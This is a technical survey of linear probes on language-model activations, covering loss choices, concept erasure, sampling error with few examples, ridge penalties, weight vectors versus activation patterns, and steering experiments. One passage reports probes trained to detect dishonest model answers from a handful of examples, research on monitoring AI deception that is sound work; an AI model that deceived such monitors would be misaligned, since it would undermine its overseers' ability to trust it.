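A more direct test is to divide the examples into bins by probe score and plot the average of each of the other principal components against that score. If the linearity condition holds, these plots are straight lines. Researchers could also fit a least squares probe and a logistic probe and report the correlation between their scores on held-out examples, which takes little extra work.

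### Zero weights

There is one case in which squared and logistic loss must agree for any distribution of activations. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, proves that three statements are equivalent:

- The average activation is the same in every class.
- The covariance between every coordinate of h and the label is zero.
- No linear predictor beats the best constant prediction under any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction.

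Replacing each example's score with the average score of its class can't raise the average loss if the loss is convex. If the class means are equal, a linear probe has the same average score for every class, so this replacement gives a constant prediction. Any linear probe therefore does no better than some constant.

The converse needs only logistic loss. If the best logistic probe has w = 0, it predicts π everywhere, and its first-order conditions for w become E[(y − π)h] = 0. The left side equals π(1 − π)δ, so δ must be zero. The same is true for least squares, whose weights Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y) are zero only if δ is zero. So if the population weights are zero under either loss, no linear probe can improve on a constant prediction under any other convex loss.

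Under some convex losses, the best probe can have zero weights even when the class means differ. Suppose 10% of examples are positive and h is a single coordinate with variance 1 in each class. Its mean is 0 for negatives and 1 for positives. The best hinge-loss probe has zero weight and gives every example a score of −1, because moving away from that constant raises the total loss on the negatives more than it lowers the total loss on the positives. Least squares and logistic regression both give h a positive weight.

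Equal class means also don't remove all information about the label. A nonlinear probe can still tell apart two classes that differ only in spread. For a numerical target, *LEACE* claims the equivalence only for squared loss, where zero weights mean zero covariance.

The theorem leads to a method for erasing a property from activations, which makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, new logistic classifiers could predict gender only at chance. Accuracy at predicting people's professions from the edited activations was 77.3%, down from 79.3%.

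Erasing a probe's weight vector w is less effective than erasing δ, the difference between the class means. In the two-coordinate example with weights (5.56, −4.44), projecting out w lowers the best linear accuracy from about 95% to 68%, because the class means still differ along the remaining direction. Projecting out δ lowers it to 50%, because only the second coordinate remains and its mean is the same in both classes. An appendix to *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) concludes more generally that projecting out a single direction can erase a binary label from all linear probes only if that direction is δ.

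An older method of erasure trains a classifier, projects out its weights and repeats. Belrose and colleagues applied it to 18 parts of speech in BERT. After 20 rounds, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech, even though the older method had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method.

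## Fitting a probe with fewer examples than dimensions

The weights discussed so far are the ones a probe would reach with unlimited examples. Language model activations have thousands of coordinates, and many probing datasets have fewer examples than that. The standard theory of sampling error covers the opposite case, in which the number of coordinates d stays fixed while the number of examples n grows.

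### Sampling error when examples are plentiful

Noise and nonlinearity both make the fitted weights vary from sample to sample, and nonlinearity does so even if h determines y exactly. For example, if y = h² and h is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the population slope is 2. The fitted line is steeper when a sample happens to contain several large values of h, and flatter when it contains several values near zero. If y were an exact linear function of h, every sample would give the same line.

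For large n, the fitted weights scatter around the population weights with covariance

(1/n) Σ⁻¹ E[e²(h − E[h])(h − E[h])ᵀ] Σ⁻¹,

where e = y − b − w·h is the probe's error. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, because Σ⁻¹ appears on both sides. To use it, a researcher replaces the averages with sample averages and e with the residuals, the errors on the training examples. Buja and colleagues stress that the formula is valid for a curved m as well as for uneven noise, since e contains both.

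The usual formula in statistical software is E[e²]Σ⁻¹/n, which assumes that the size of the error is unrelated to h. For a single weight w_j, the correct variance divided by the usual one is

E[e²r_j²] / (E[e²]E[r_j²]),

where r_j is again the part of h_j that the other coordinates don't linearly predict. The ratio exceeds 1 if the errors are largest where r_j is far from zero. In the example, e is z² − 1 and r_j is z, where z is standard normal, so the ratio is 10/2 = 5. With 1,000 examples the usual standard error is 0.045, but the slope really varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

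The usual standard error can also be too large. Suppose h is standard normal and y = 1 when h plus independent standard normal noise is positive. The errors are largest near the middle of the range, the ratio is 0.53, and the usual standard error is 37% too large. Buja and colleagues found both problems in a single regression on homelessness in Los Angeles. The sandwich formula raised the standard error for the share of industrial property from 0.32 to 0.59 and lowered the one for median income from 0.19 to 0.11. They expect the usual standard error to be too small more often than too large, because curves tend to depart most from a line at the extremes.

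Resampling is an alternative to the formula. The researcher draws n pairs (h, y) from the dataset with replacement, refits the probe, repeats this many times and measures how much the weights vary. In the homelessness data, the results were within 6% of the sandwich standard errors. It is important to resample whole pairs, because keeping the activations fixed and shuffling the residuals among them treats the nonlinearity as if it were noise that could have occurred at any activation.

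### As d approaches n

Both methods rely on n being much larger than d. Suppose d is 4,096, n is 5,000, the activations are normal, m is linear, and the noise has constant variance. The variance of the weights is then about 5.5 times what the large-sample formula gives with the true Σ, because the inverse of the sample covariance is a poor estimate of Σ⁻¹.

The residuals are also misleading. A probe with 4,097 free parameters can fit its 5,000 labels so closely that the average squared residual is only 18% of the noise variance. Multiplying the residuals by a constant can correct their average size, but only about 18% of the variance of each residual comes from that example's own error, and the rest comes from the errors of other examples. The residuals therefore contain little information about where in activation space the errors are large, which the sandwich formula needs.

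Resampling fails because a resample of 5,000 pairs contains only about 3,160 distinct pairs, fewer than the number of coordinates. Every refit therefore has infinitely many solutions, even though the original fit had only one.

A researcher can avoid this by first reducing the activations to a few principal components. With Yao and colleagues' 64 components and 3,200 training questions, the large-sample theory is reasonable again. But the theory describes the best linear approximation using only those 64 components, and anything outside them gets a weight of zero.

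### Least squares with more coordinates than examples

A least-squares probe with an intercept can match all n training labels exactly if the activations have d ≥ n − 1 dimensions and no training activation is an affine combination of the others. It could match random labels just as well, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the label.

Many weight vectors achieve this perfect fit. If we add to w a vector perpendicular to all the differences between training activations, every training prediction changes by the same amount, which the intercept can absorb. The usual choice is the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm solution. It has no component in these perpendicular directions, so it is a weighted sum of the centred training activations (the activations minus their mean). Gradient descent on centred activations also finds it if the weights start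 at zero, because every step adds a combination of those activations.

The shortest solution needn't be close to the population weights. Suppose that y = h₂ exactly and the training set has two examples, whose activations differ by (3, 1) and whose targets differ by 1. The shortest w that fits them is (0.3, 0.1). The probe relies mostly on the irrelevant h₁ because the two examples happen to differ more in h₁ than in h₂.

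Wei and colleagues point out that when m is linear and there is no noise, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the centred training activations. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions and there are 1,000 examples, this projection has a cosine of about 0.49 with the true weights. Two probes fitted to separate samples of that size would have a cosine of about 0.24 with each other. Noise and nonlinearity lower these cosines further, because a probe that matches every label has to fit them too.

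### Logistic regression on separable data

The same datasets cause a different problem for logistic regression. If the hyperplane given by w and b separates the training examples, doubling w and b makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss. This is true however large w and b already are, so no finite solution exists. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of logistic probes with a ridge penalty, reports that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable.

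Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that when gradient descent takes small enough steps, the length of w keeps growing while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane whose distance from the nearest training examples is as large as possible. Both changes happen very slowly. The length grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps give a w only about twice as long as a thousand steps do. The direction a researcher gets may therefore depend on when training stopped.

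Only the examples nearest the boundary determine the maximum-margin direction. For example, let 99 positives lie at (3, 0) and one at (0.5, 1), with the negatives at the mirror images (−3, 0) and (−0.5, −1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), along the line between the two unusual examples. Moving the other 198 examples along h₁, away from the boundary, would not change this direction. The difference of means of those 198 examples points along h₁ and has a cosine of about 0.45 with the maximum-margin direction.

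The population logistic weights depend on the probability of a positive label everywhere in activation space. If the classes overlap in the population, those weights are finite, and the training set is separable only because it is small. The maximum-margin direction then depends on which training examples happen to lie near the boundary. With very many dimensions, all the training examples may be equally close to the boundary. The maximum-margin solution is then also the minimum-norm solution for labels of −1 and 1, so it shares that solution's weaknesses.

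### What a ridge penalty does to the target

A ridge penalty gives both losses a unique finite solution (for logistic loss, the data must include both classes). It also changes what the probe estimates. With unlimited data, least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² gives

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Cov(h, y),

where I is the identity matrix. Along a principal component with variance s, the penalised weight is s/(s + λ) times the unpenalised one. If λ is 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight and a component with variance 0.01 keeps 1%.

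When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w_λ is close to Cov(h, y)/λ. For a 0/1 label, this is π(1 − π)δ/λ, so the direction of the weights approaches that of the difference of means, δ. Logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept has the same limiting direction, because a large penalty pushes every prediction towards π and w becomes proportional to E[(y − π)h], which is π(1 − π)δ.

The two-coordinate example with δ = (2, 0) and a within-class correlation of 0.8 shows the whole range. For balanced normal classes, the least squares solutions are:

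| λ | Direction of w | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 95% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 92% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.997 | 86% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 1 | 84% |

These are population values, so more data wouldn't bring the last three rows closer to the first. A penalised probe makes the best compromise between closeness to m(h) and short weights, so it is not the best linear approximation to m(h). Its weights also depend on the distribution of activations even when m is linear, because (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw₀ changes with Σ. A researcher who uses the same penalty on two prompt sets can therefore get different directions from the same linear relation.

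The scale of the activations also affects the weights. If a researcher standardises the activations, applies a large penalty and converts the weights back to the original coordinates, the jth weight is proportional to δ_j divided by the variance of h_j, not to δ_j alone.

Omitting the penalty doesn't avoid this when examples are scarce. Wei and colleagues use results about large random matrices to define an effective penalty κ, which stays positive even when λ is zero if d exceeds n. In that case κ is the number that satisfies

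Σ_k s_k/(s_k + κ) = n,

where s_k is the variance along principal component k and the sum runs over all d components. Their approximation implies that the minimum-norm solution, averaged over many noiseless training sets of size n, has the same weights as a ridge fit to unlimited data with penalty κ. For example, let 100 components have variance 100 and 3,996 have variance 1. With 1,000 examples κ is about 3.4, so the average solution keeps 97% of the weight on the high-variance components and 23% on the rest. Each individual solution also varies around this average.

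### Nonlinearity as one more source of noise

Wei and colleagues treat the part of y that no linear function predicts as one additional, imaginary coordinate. This coordinate equals the residual multiplied by a tiny number √t, and its weight is 1/√t. Their product is the residual, so y becomes a noiseless linear function of d + 1 coordinates. As t shrinks, the extra coordinate has almost no variance, and ridge regression gives it almost none of the weight it would need. The fitted probe therefore approaches the one fitted without the extra coordinate.

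The same formula for the prediction error then covers noise and nonlinearity, and only their total variance matters. This requires the random-matrix approximation to still hold after the extra coordinate is added. Known proofs cover activations that are linear functions of independent variables. They don't automatically cover the nonlinearity, which is uncorrelated with h but can depend on it strongly. In the one-dimensional example y = h², nonlinearity produced five times the sampling variance that noise of the same size would have. With thousands of coordinates, this effect is probably weaker for most coordinates, because each is only loosely related to the size of the total error.

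The approximation did well when Wei and colleagues tested a formula that predicts error on new data by scaling up the training error. Most of their image representations were vectors of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms.

But this success concerns only predictions, and the weights may not settle even as the predictions improve. In one of their experiments, on an untrained network, the length of the minimum-norm weight vector grew faster than the square root of n while the error on new data fell.

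Gao and colleagues later applied related theory to ridge-penalised logistic probes. They assume that activations are normal with equal variance in every direction and that the logistic model is true, so their theory doesn't cover misspecification. It predicts that accuracy depends on n and d mainly through the ratio n/d. When they varied n in 12 combinations of language model, dataset and layer, predictions based on the theory had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual accuracies. That figure uses the best penalty from a grid for each combination, so it is somewhat optimistic.

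Their theory also relates the cosine between two probes' weight vectors to how closely each matches the true direction. Suppose that each weight vector is the true direction plus an error, and that the two errors are perpendicular to the true direction and to each other. If the two vectors have a cosine of c, each has a cosine of √c with the true direction. A cosine of 0.5 between the probes would then mean that each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. If both probes share a bias, for instance from the same penalty, comparing them can't reveal it.

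### How well independently fitted directions agree

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between directions for sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. (Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word.) In English, Hausa and Yoruba, they collected 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each pair with one pleased and one annoyed message. They used ten topics to choose a layer. They repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, estimated a direction from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions.

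Each group contained at most 64 messages, far fewer than the number of coordinates. These are the results for English with the last token's activation:

| Model | Agreement, difference of means | Agreement, logistic weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 98% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | 0.40 | 99% |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 | 0.48 | 97% |

Separate logistic probes, trained on the ten topics and tested on the other fifteen, were nearly perfectly accurate at layers where logistic weights from two groups of topics agreed only moderately. Agreement was even lower in Yoruba. For Gemma 4 E2B, it was about 0.1 for the difference of means and about zero for the logistic weights, but a probe still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

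The difference of means agreed better than the logistic weights in all 23 comparisons that Said and colleagues could make, although the confidence interval for the gap included zero in six of them. Some advantage is expected, because estimating δ only requires two averages, while a logistic fit also has to estimate which directions help cancel irrelevant variation, and 64 messages contain little information about that. The comparison also favoured the difference of means because the researchers had chosen the layers where it agreed best and used one fixed penalty for all the logistic probes. The two methods have different targets, so δ can be steadier without being a better estimate of the logistic direction.

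Sampling error may not be the only reason for the disagreement. The two groups covered different topics, so their activations probably came from somewhat different distributions. If m is curved, the two groups would then have different population weights.

High agreement doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful either. When Said and colleagues averaged activations over tokens at an early layer of AfroLlama, the Yoruba difference of means had an agreement of 0.94 between the two groups of topics. But its cosine with a direction for sentence length had an absolute value of 0.997, so the agreement reflected the length of the messages.

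Gao and colleagues used a more forgiving measure of stability. They dropped a random 20% of the examples, refitted the probe, repeated this 20 times and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting weight vectors. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 when they tuned the ridge penalty on validation data and 0.81 when they fixed it at a weak value. Across a larger set of 36 combinations, the tuned probes were also 3.5 percentage points more accurate on average. The difference of means was more stable than either probe but 7 percentage points less accurate than the tuned probes.

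These cosines aren't comparable with those for sentiment, because any two of the refitted probes share about 80% of their training examples. If the training activations were all perpendicular and equally long, and each had the same influence on the fit, the weight vector would be the sum of the activations, each with a plus or minus sign set by its label. Two probes sharing 80% of their examples would then have a cosine of 0.8 even if the labels were random. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so 0.8 isn't an exact baseline, but a cosine of 0.81 is much less reassuring than it looks.

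The improvement from tuning is still informative because both kinds of probe had the same overlap. The weak fixed penalty was 1/n on the average loss, the same as Said and colleagues used under the usual software convention. A stronger penalty might therefore have made their logistic weights agree better. Part of that gain would come from moving the target towards δ, which is easier to estimate.

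### Stable scores and unstable weights

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a more extreme shortage, testing whether a probe could detect a rare behaviour, such as deception, from one to ten known cases. They trained several kinds of probe, not all of them linear, on spam emails and on dishonest answers. When they used all the available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers) instead of only as many negatives as positives, the AUROC of the five best probes rose by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

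Extra negatives help only so much, and the difference of means gives some idea of why. The covariance of its sampling error is Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives and Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the two classes' covariances. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term. If the classes have the same covariance and there are three positives, going from three negatives to 1,750 nearly halves the error variance. The remaining error comes almost entirely from the peculiarities of the three positives, such as their topic or length.

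"Reliable" in the title refers to AUROC and to the share of positives that a probe finds at a false-positive rate of 1%. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't compare the weights of probes trained on different positives, so their results don't show that a handful of examples determines a direction.

Scores can be stable when weights are not, because weight errors in low-variance directions barely affect the scores. Suppose one coordinate has variance 100 and carries the property, while 1,000 others have variance 0.01 and are irrelevant, and all are uncorrelated. Two probes give the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the others independent random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The cosine between their weight vectors is about 0.09, but the correlation between their outputs is 0.999. Either probe would work for scoring similar inputs, but someone who interprets the weight vector as a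 direction, or adds it to activations, would be working mostly with the random part.

A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable scores. Two probes can separate the classes equally well on average but disagree about individual examples, as Yao and colleagues' Twitter and Reddit probes did about which questions ranked highest. To test whether a probe's scores and direction are stable, a researcher can split the data in half, keeping examples from the same topic or template together, and fit a probe on each half. The correlation between the two probes' outputs on held-out examples measures the stability of the scores, and the cosine between their weight vectors, on a stated scale, measures the stability of the direction.

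## The weight vector and the direction in which activations change

A truth probe's weight vector w is used to compute a score from an activation, and it needn't point in the direction in which the activations of true and false statements differ. This matters if a researcher adds w to a false statement's activation to make a model treat the statement as true. In the two-coordinate example with weights (0.368, −0.294), the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Adding w would also lower the second coordinate, which has the same average in both classes.

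### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they fitted classifiers to recordings from many channels, such as electrodes or points in a brain scan. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an extraction filter from an activation pattern. The filter is the set of weights that recovers a signal from the channels, and someone building a brain–computer interface needs a good one. The pattern, which a surgeon needs when deciding where to cut, shows how strongly and with what sign the signal appears in each channel.

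In the simplest example, one channel records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The signal appears only in the first channel, so the pattern is (1, 0), even though both filter weights have the same size.

The channel that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The resulting score correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

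To get from a filter to its pattern, write the activation as a multiple of the probe's output s = w·h plus a remainder e:

h = E[h] + a(s − E[s]) + e.

Haufe and colleagues require e to be uncorrelated with s, so that a captures all the linear variation that goes with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(h, s) = a·Var(s). Since Cov(h, w·h) = Σw, the only solution is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

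The denominator affects only the length of a, so the pattern points in the direction of Σw. Σw is parallel to w only if w lies along a principal component of the activations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, this is true of every w.

### The pattern of a least squares probe

The normal equations say that Σw = Cov(h, y). A researcher can therefore find the pattern of a least squares probe without fitting the probe, by computing the covariance of each coordinate with the label. For a 0/1 label the result is

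Σw = π(1 − π)δ.

This holds whatever the form of m(h). In the two-coordinate example, Σ has variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so the pattern is

(2·0.368 − 0.8·0.294, 0.8·0.368 − 0.294) = (0.5, 0).

The second weight cancels noise that the two coordinates share, and it leaves no trace in the pattern.

Regressing the activation on the label, instead of the label on the activation, avoids misspecification when the label is yes-or-no. Such a label has only two values, so a line through the two class means fits the average activation exactly. The linear model can still be wrong for a numerical label such as latitude. If the average activation follows a curve as latitude increases, Cov(h, y) gives only the slope of the best straight line.

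An exact pattern can still be uninformative, because δ is zero whenever the two classes differ only in spread.

The pattern also depends on the prompts, but differently from the weights. If m(h) is linear, it determines w but not Σw, which changes with Σ. If only the share of positives changes, δ stays the same, but w can rotate. Before comparing vectors from two datasets, a researcher has to decide whether the datasets are more likely to share m(h) or the distribution of activations within each class.

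Weights and patterns also respond differently to a change of coordinates. When h becomes Ah, the weights become A⁻ᵀw, but the difference of means becomes Aδ. The cosine between w and δ therefore depends on the coordinates. In coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity matrix, the least squares weights and δ are parallel, however low their cosine was in the original coordinates.

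Steering adds a displacement to an activation, and δ is a displacement. Steering with w instead uses the coefficients of a scoring rule as a displacement, and the same procedure would edit the network differently if the activations were written in other coordinates.

### Logistic and penalised probes

For a logistic probe with an unpenalised fit, the first-order conditions give

Cov(h, p) = Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)δ,

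where p is the probe's predicted probability. The pattern Σw is the covariance of h with the score s, which is the log-odds of p. The two covariances are parallel if the average activation given the score is a linear function of the score.

Without that condition they can differ a lot. In the earlier example, three tight clusters at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999. If the clusters are equally common, the covariance of h with p is (0.033, 0.066), so both coordinates are higher on average among positives. The covariance of h with the score is (−0.28, 1.29). Its first entry is negative because the cluster with by far the highest log-odds has h₁ = 0.

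Haufe and colleagues note that Cov(h, y) can replace the pattern of any decoder, and that this substitution is exact for least squares. For a logistic probe in the cluster example, Cov(h, y) describes how activations vary with the label, whereas the pattern Σw describes how they vary with the probe's score.

A ridge penalty breaks the identity even for least squares. The penalised equations are (Σ + λI)w = Cov(h, y), so

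Σw = Cov(h, y) − λw.

With λ = 1 in the two-coordinate example, the pattern is (0.31, 0.07), and its cosine with δ is 0.97. As λ grows, this cosine falls towards 0.93, even though the weights approach δ. A researcher who wants the difference of means should compute it directly.

### 150 probes on chains of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared weights, patterns and differences of means in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. For each question, they had the model write out its reasoning and saved the activation of every token. They then ran the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with one of the saved activations. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the saved activation "recovering", and otherwise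 "failed". On average, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

They fitted a logistic probe with a ridge penalty for each task, at three late layers of each model, which makes 150 probes. At the middle of the three layers, the average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. They fitted the probes to standardised activations and converted the weights back to the original coordinates before comparing them:

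| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means, least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Mehrafarin and Konstas produced the refits by cross-validation. They divided each task's questions into five folds and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fold each time. Any two versions therefore share three quarters of their training questions, which raises the cosines, as it did for Gao and colleagues' refits, but 0.82 is the figure for the worst of ten pairs. For some tasks, the probes had little training data relative to their number of weights. On multistep arithmetic, a LLaMA probe has 4,096 weights, and its balanced training set works out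 to about 6,000 activations, many of them from the same chains of reasoning.

The cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means is higher than the theory guarantees for penalised logistic probes. The linearity condition may nearly hold for these activations. The high cosine could also arise because a few directions have far more variance than the rest, in which case multiplying almost any vector by Σ turns it towards them. The earlier example had one coordinate with variance 100 and 1,000 others with variance 0.01. In that example, a weight vector with equal entries has a cosine of about 0.03 with the high-variance coordinate, but its pattern has a cosine of more than 0.999 with the same coordinate. A difference of means that is large along that coordinate would match the pattern of nearly any probe.

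The patterns of random weight vectors would make a useful baseline, as would those of the control probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained on shuffled labels. If these baseline patterns also had cosines near 1 with the difference of means, the agreement would be weak evidence about the probes. The pattern's stability calls for the same caution, because multiplying by Σ shrinks errors in low-variance directions, where much of the sampling error in the weights lies.

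The low cosine between the weights and the pattern doesn't have this problem. It shows that the weights are a very poor estimate of the difference between recovering and failed activations, at least in the model's own coordinates.

### The argument about truth directions

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a geometric case for using the difference of means as a truth direction. Imagine that an activation is a sum of contributions from two features and some noise:

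h = ya + zc + e.

Here y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and a is the change in activations when a statement is true rather than false. The variable z is another feature, such as how common the statement's subject is, and c is the direction in which the network represents it. Suppose z is statistically independent of y, but a and c aren't perpendicular.

Since z has the same average among true and false statements, its contribution cancels in the difference of means, and δ = a. A classifier, however, is trained to separate the classes, so its weights also depend on how much z varies. Variation in z moves activations along c, and because c has a component along a, the classes overlap more along a. Weights closer to perpendicular to c reduce the effect of this variation. If z varies a great deal and there is little other noise, the trained weights are almost perpendicular to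 c.

The two-coordinate example has this structure, with a = (2, 0), c = (1, 1), a variance of 0.8 for z, and independent noise with variance 0.2 in each coordinate. Each coordinate therefore has a within-class variance of 1, and the two have a within-class correlation of 0.8. The weights point along (1, −0.8), and if the independent noise vanished, they would point along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to c.

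Steering with the weights means adding a multiple of w to an activation. One such multiple is (1.11, −0.89), which equals a − 0.89c. Adding it to a false statement's activation contributes the full truth displacement but also lowers z by 0.89, or one standard deviation, so the edited activation would represent a true statement with a less common subject.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes the same distinction for pairs of statements that differ in truth, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". A researcher may want either the normal vector of a hyperplane that separates the two members of each pair or the translation that carries one member onto the other. In the ideal case, the difference between the two activations in every pair lies along the translation, and their sum, after subtracting the overall mean, lies in the hyperplane.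 The two directions are the same if the network represents the other features perpendicular to the translation.

Pairs can also be used to test whether truth has a single translation direction, which class averages can't. If it does, the differences within pairs should all be parallel, apart from noise. Widely scattered differences would suggest that negation moves the activation differently for different statements, and δ would then be only the average of these differences.

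The argument requires truth to add the same vector to every activation and z to be independent of truth in the dataset. It doesn't establish that later layers respond to a change in the activations along the direction a; showing that would take an experiment.

### Steering along a range of directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that detects a property best also changes the model's behaviour most. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer a little before the middle of each network. Earlier studies had usually compared a trained probe with the difference of means. They instead constructed a continuous range of directions between two extremes:

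w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ.

λ works like a ridge penalty, so a larger value brings the direction closer to δ. The directions tested were δ itself and those given by 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate.

For truthfulness, they used 817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers, and kept about half of these for testing. For sentiment, they used 2,000 restaurant and business reviews. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. To score it as a steering vector, they added a multiple of it to the activations from the end of the prompt onward. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they had the model continue a review after the words "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of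 eight positive words against eight negative ones.

A longer push usually has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more, so comparing directions at equal length could favour whichever is more disruptive. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions' steering effects at the same small level of disruption. They measured disruption as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the push, after 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

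The best probes, at λ = τ or 3τ, had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The strongest steering directions were closer to the difference of means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of δ, and no direction was clearly better than δ.

Sentiment didn't follow this pattern. The best probe steered about as well as δ, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect, and intermediate directions did better than both. The direction at the λ that worked best on half of the held-out reviews had 27% to 56% more effect than δ on the other half.

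They suspected that the texts were responsible. The sentiment probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. In a control experiment, they estimated the directions from the steering prompts themselves. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of δ:

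| Property and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen λ, original texts | Chosen λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

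With matched texts, the results for sentiment look much more like those for truthfulness. The direction at τ becomes a weak steering vector, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappears in two models and shrinks in the third. The opposite happens for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at τ now steers better than δ, mostly because δ's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 once the instruction was removed.

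The more modest finding holds under all of these changes. In every row, the range of best steering directions lies closer to δ than the range of best probes does. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. It was also true for rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough for a comparison.

A simple calculation explains much of this. If only the component of a push that lies along δ affects the behaviour, the effect of pushing in a direction is proportional to that direction's cosine with δ, multiplied by how far one can push before reaching the side-effect limit. At the probe end of the range, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as along δ. The calculation predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00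 across the 14 directions.

For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the calculation underestimated how well the intermediate directions would do, so something perpendicular to δ was also steering the models. In Gemma the predictions were too low throughout, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute to a large component of Gemma's δ that neither detects the property nor changes the behaviour.

These results concern directions computed from a formula, with fewer examples than coordinates. The direction a trained logistic probe learns may differ from all of them. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a vector with an AUROC of 0.97 will steer well.

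Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, which works differently for displacements and scoring rules. They used neutral text to fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and another in the reverse direction. A displacement goes through the forward map, but a scoring rule goes through the transpose of the reverse map, because the second model's activations must be mapped back before the rule can score them. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes, and the transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of its own differences of means. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral ones.

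### Is the pattern the direction of the property?

It is tempting to conclude that w is a mere tool for prediction and that δ is the real direction of the property. But δ contains the effect of everything that differs on average between the classes. In the formula h = ya + zc + e, suppose that z is higher by an amount k among true statements. The difference of means is then

δ = a + kc.

With k = 1 in the two-coordinate example, δ becomes (3, 1), about 18 degrees away from a. The least squares weights, which were never parallel to a, rotate by only 6 degrees, from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.64). The correlated feature z affects them less than it affects δ because z also varies a lot within each class, which makes it a noisy predictor of the label. Said and colleagues' results for Yoruba were an extreme case, in which the supposed sentiment direction was almost exactly a direction for sentence length.

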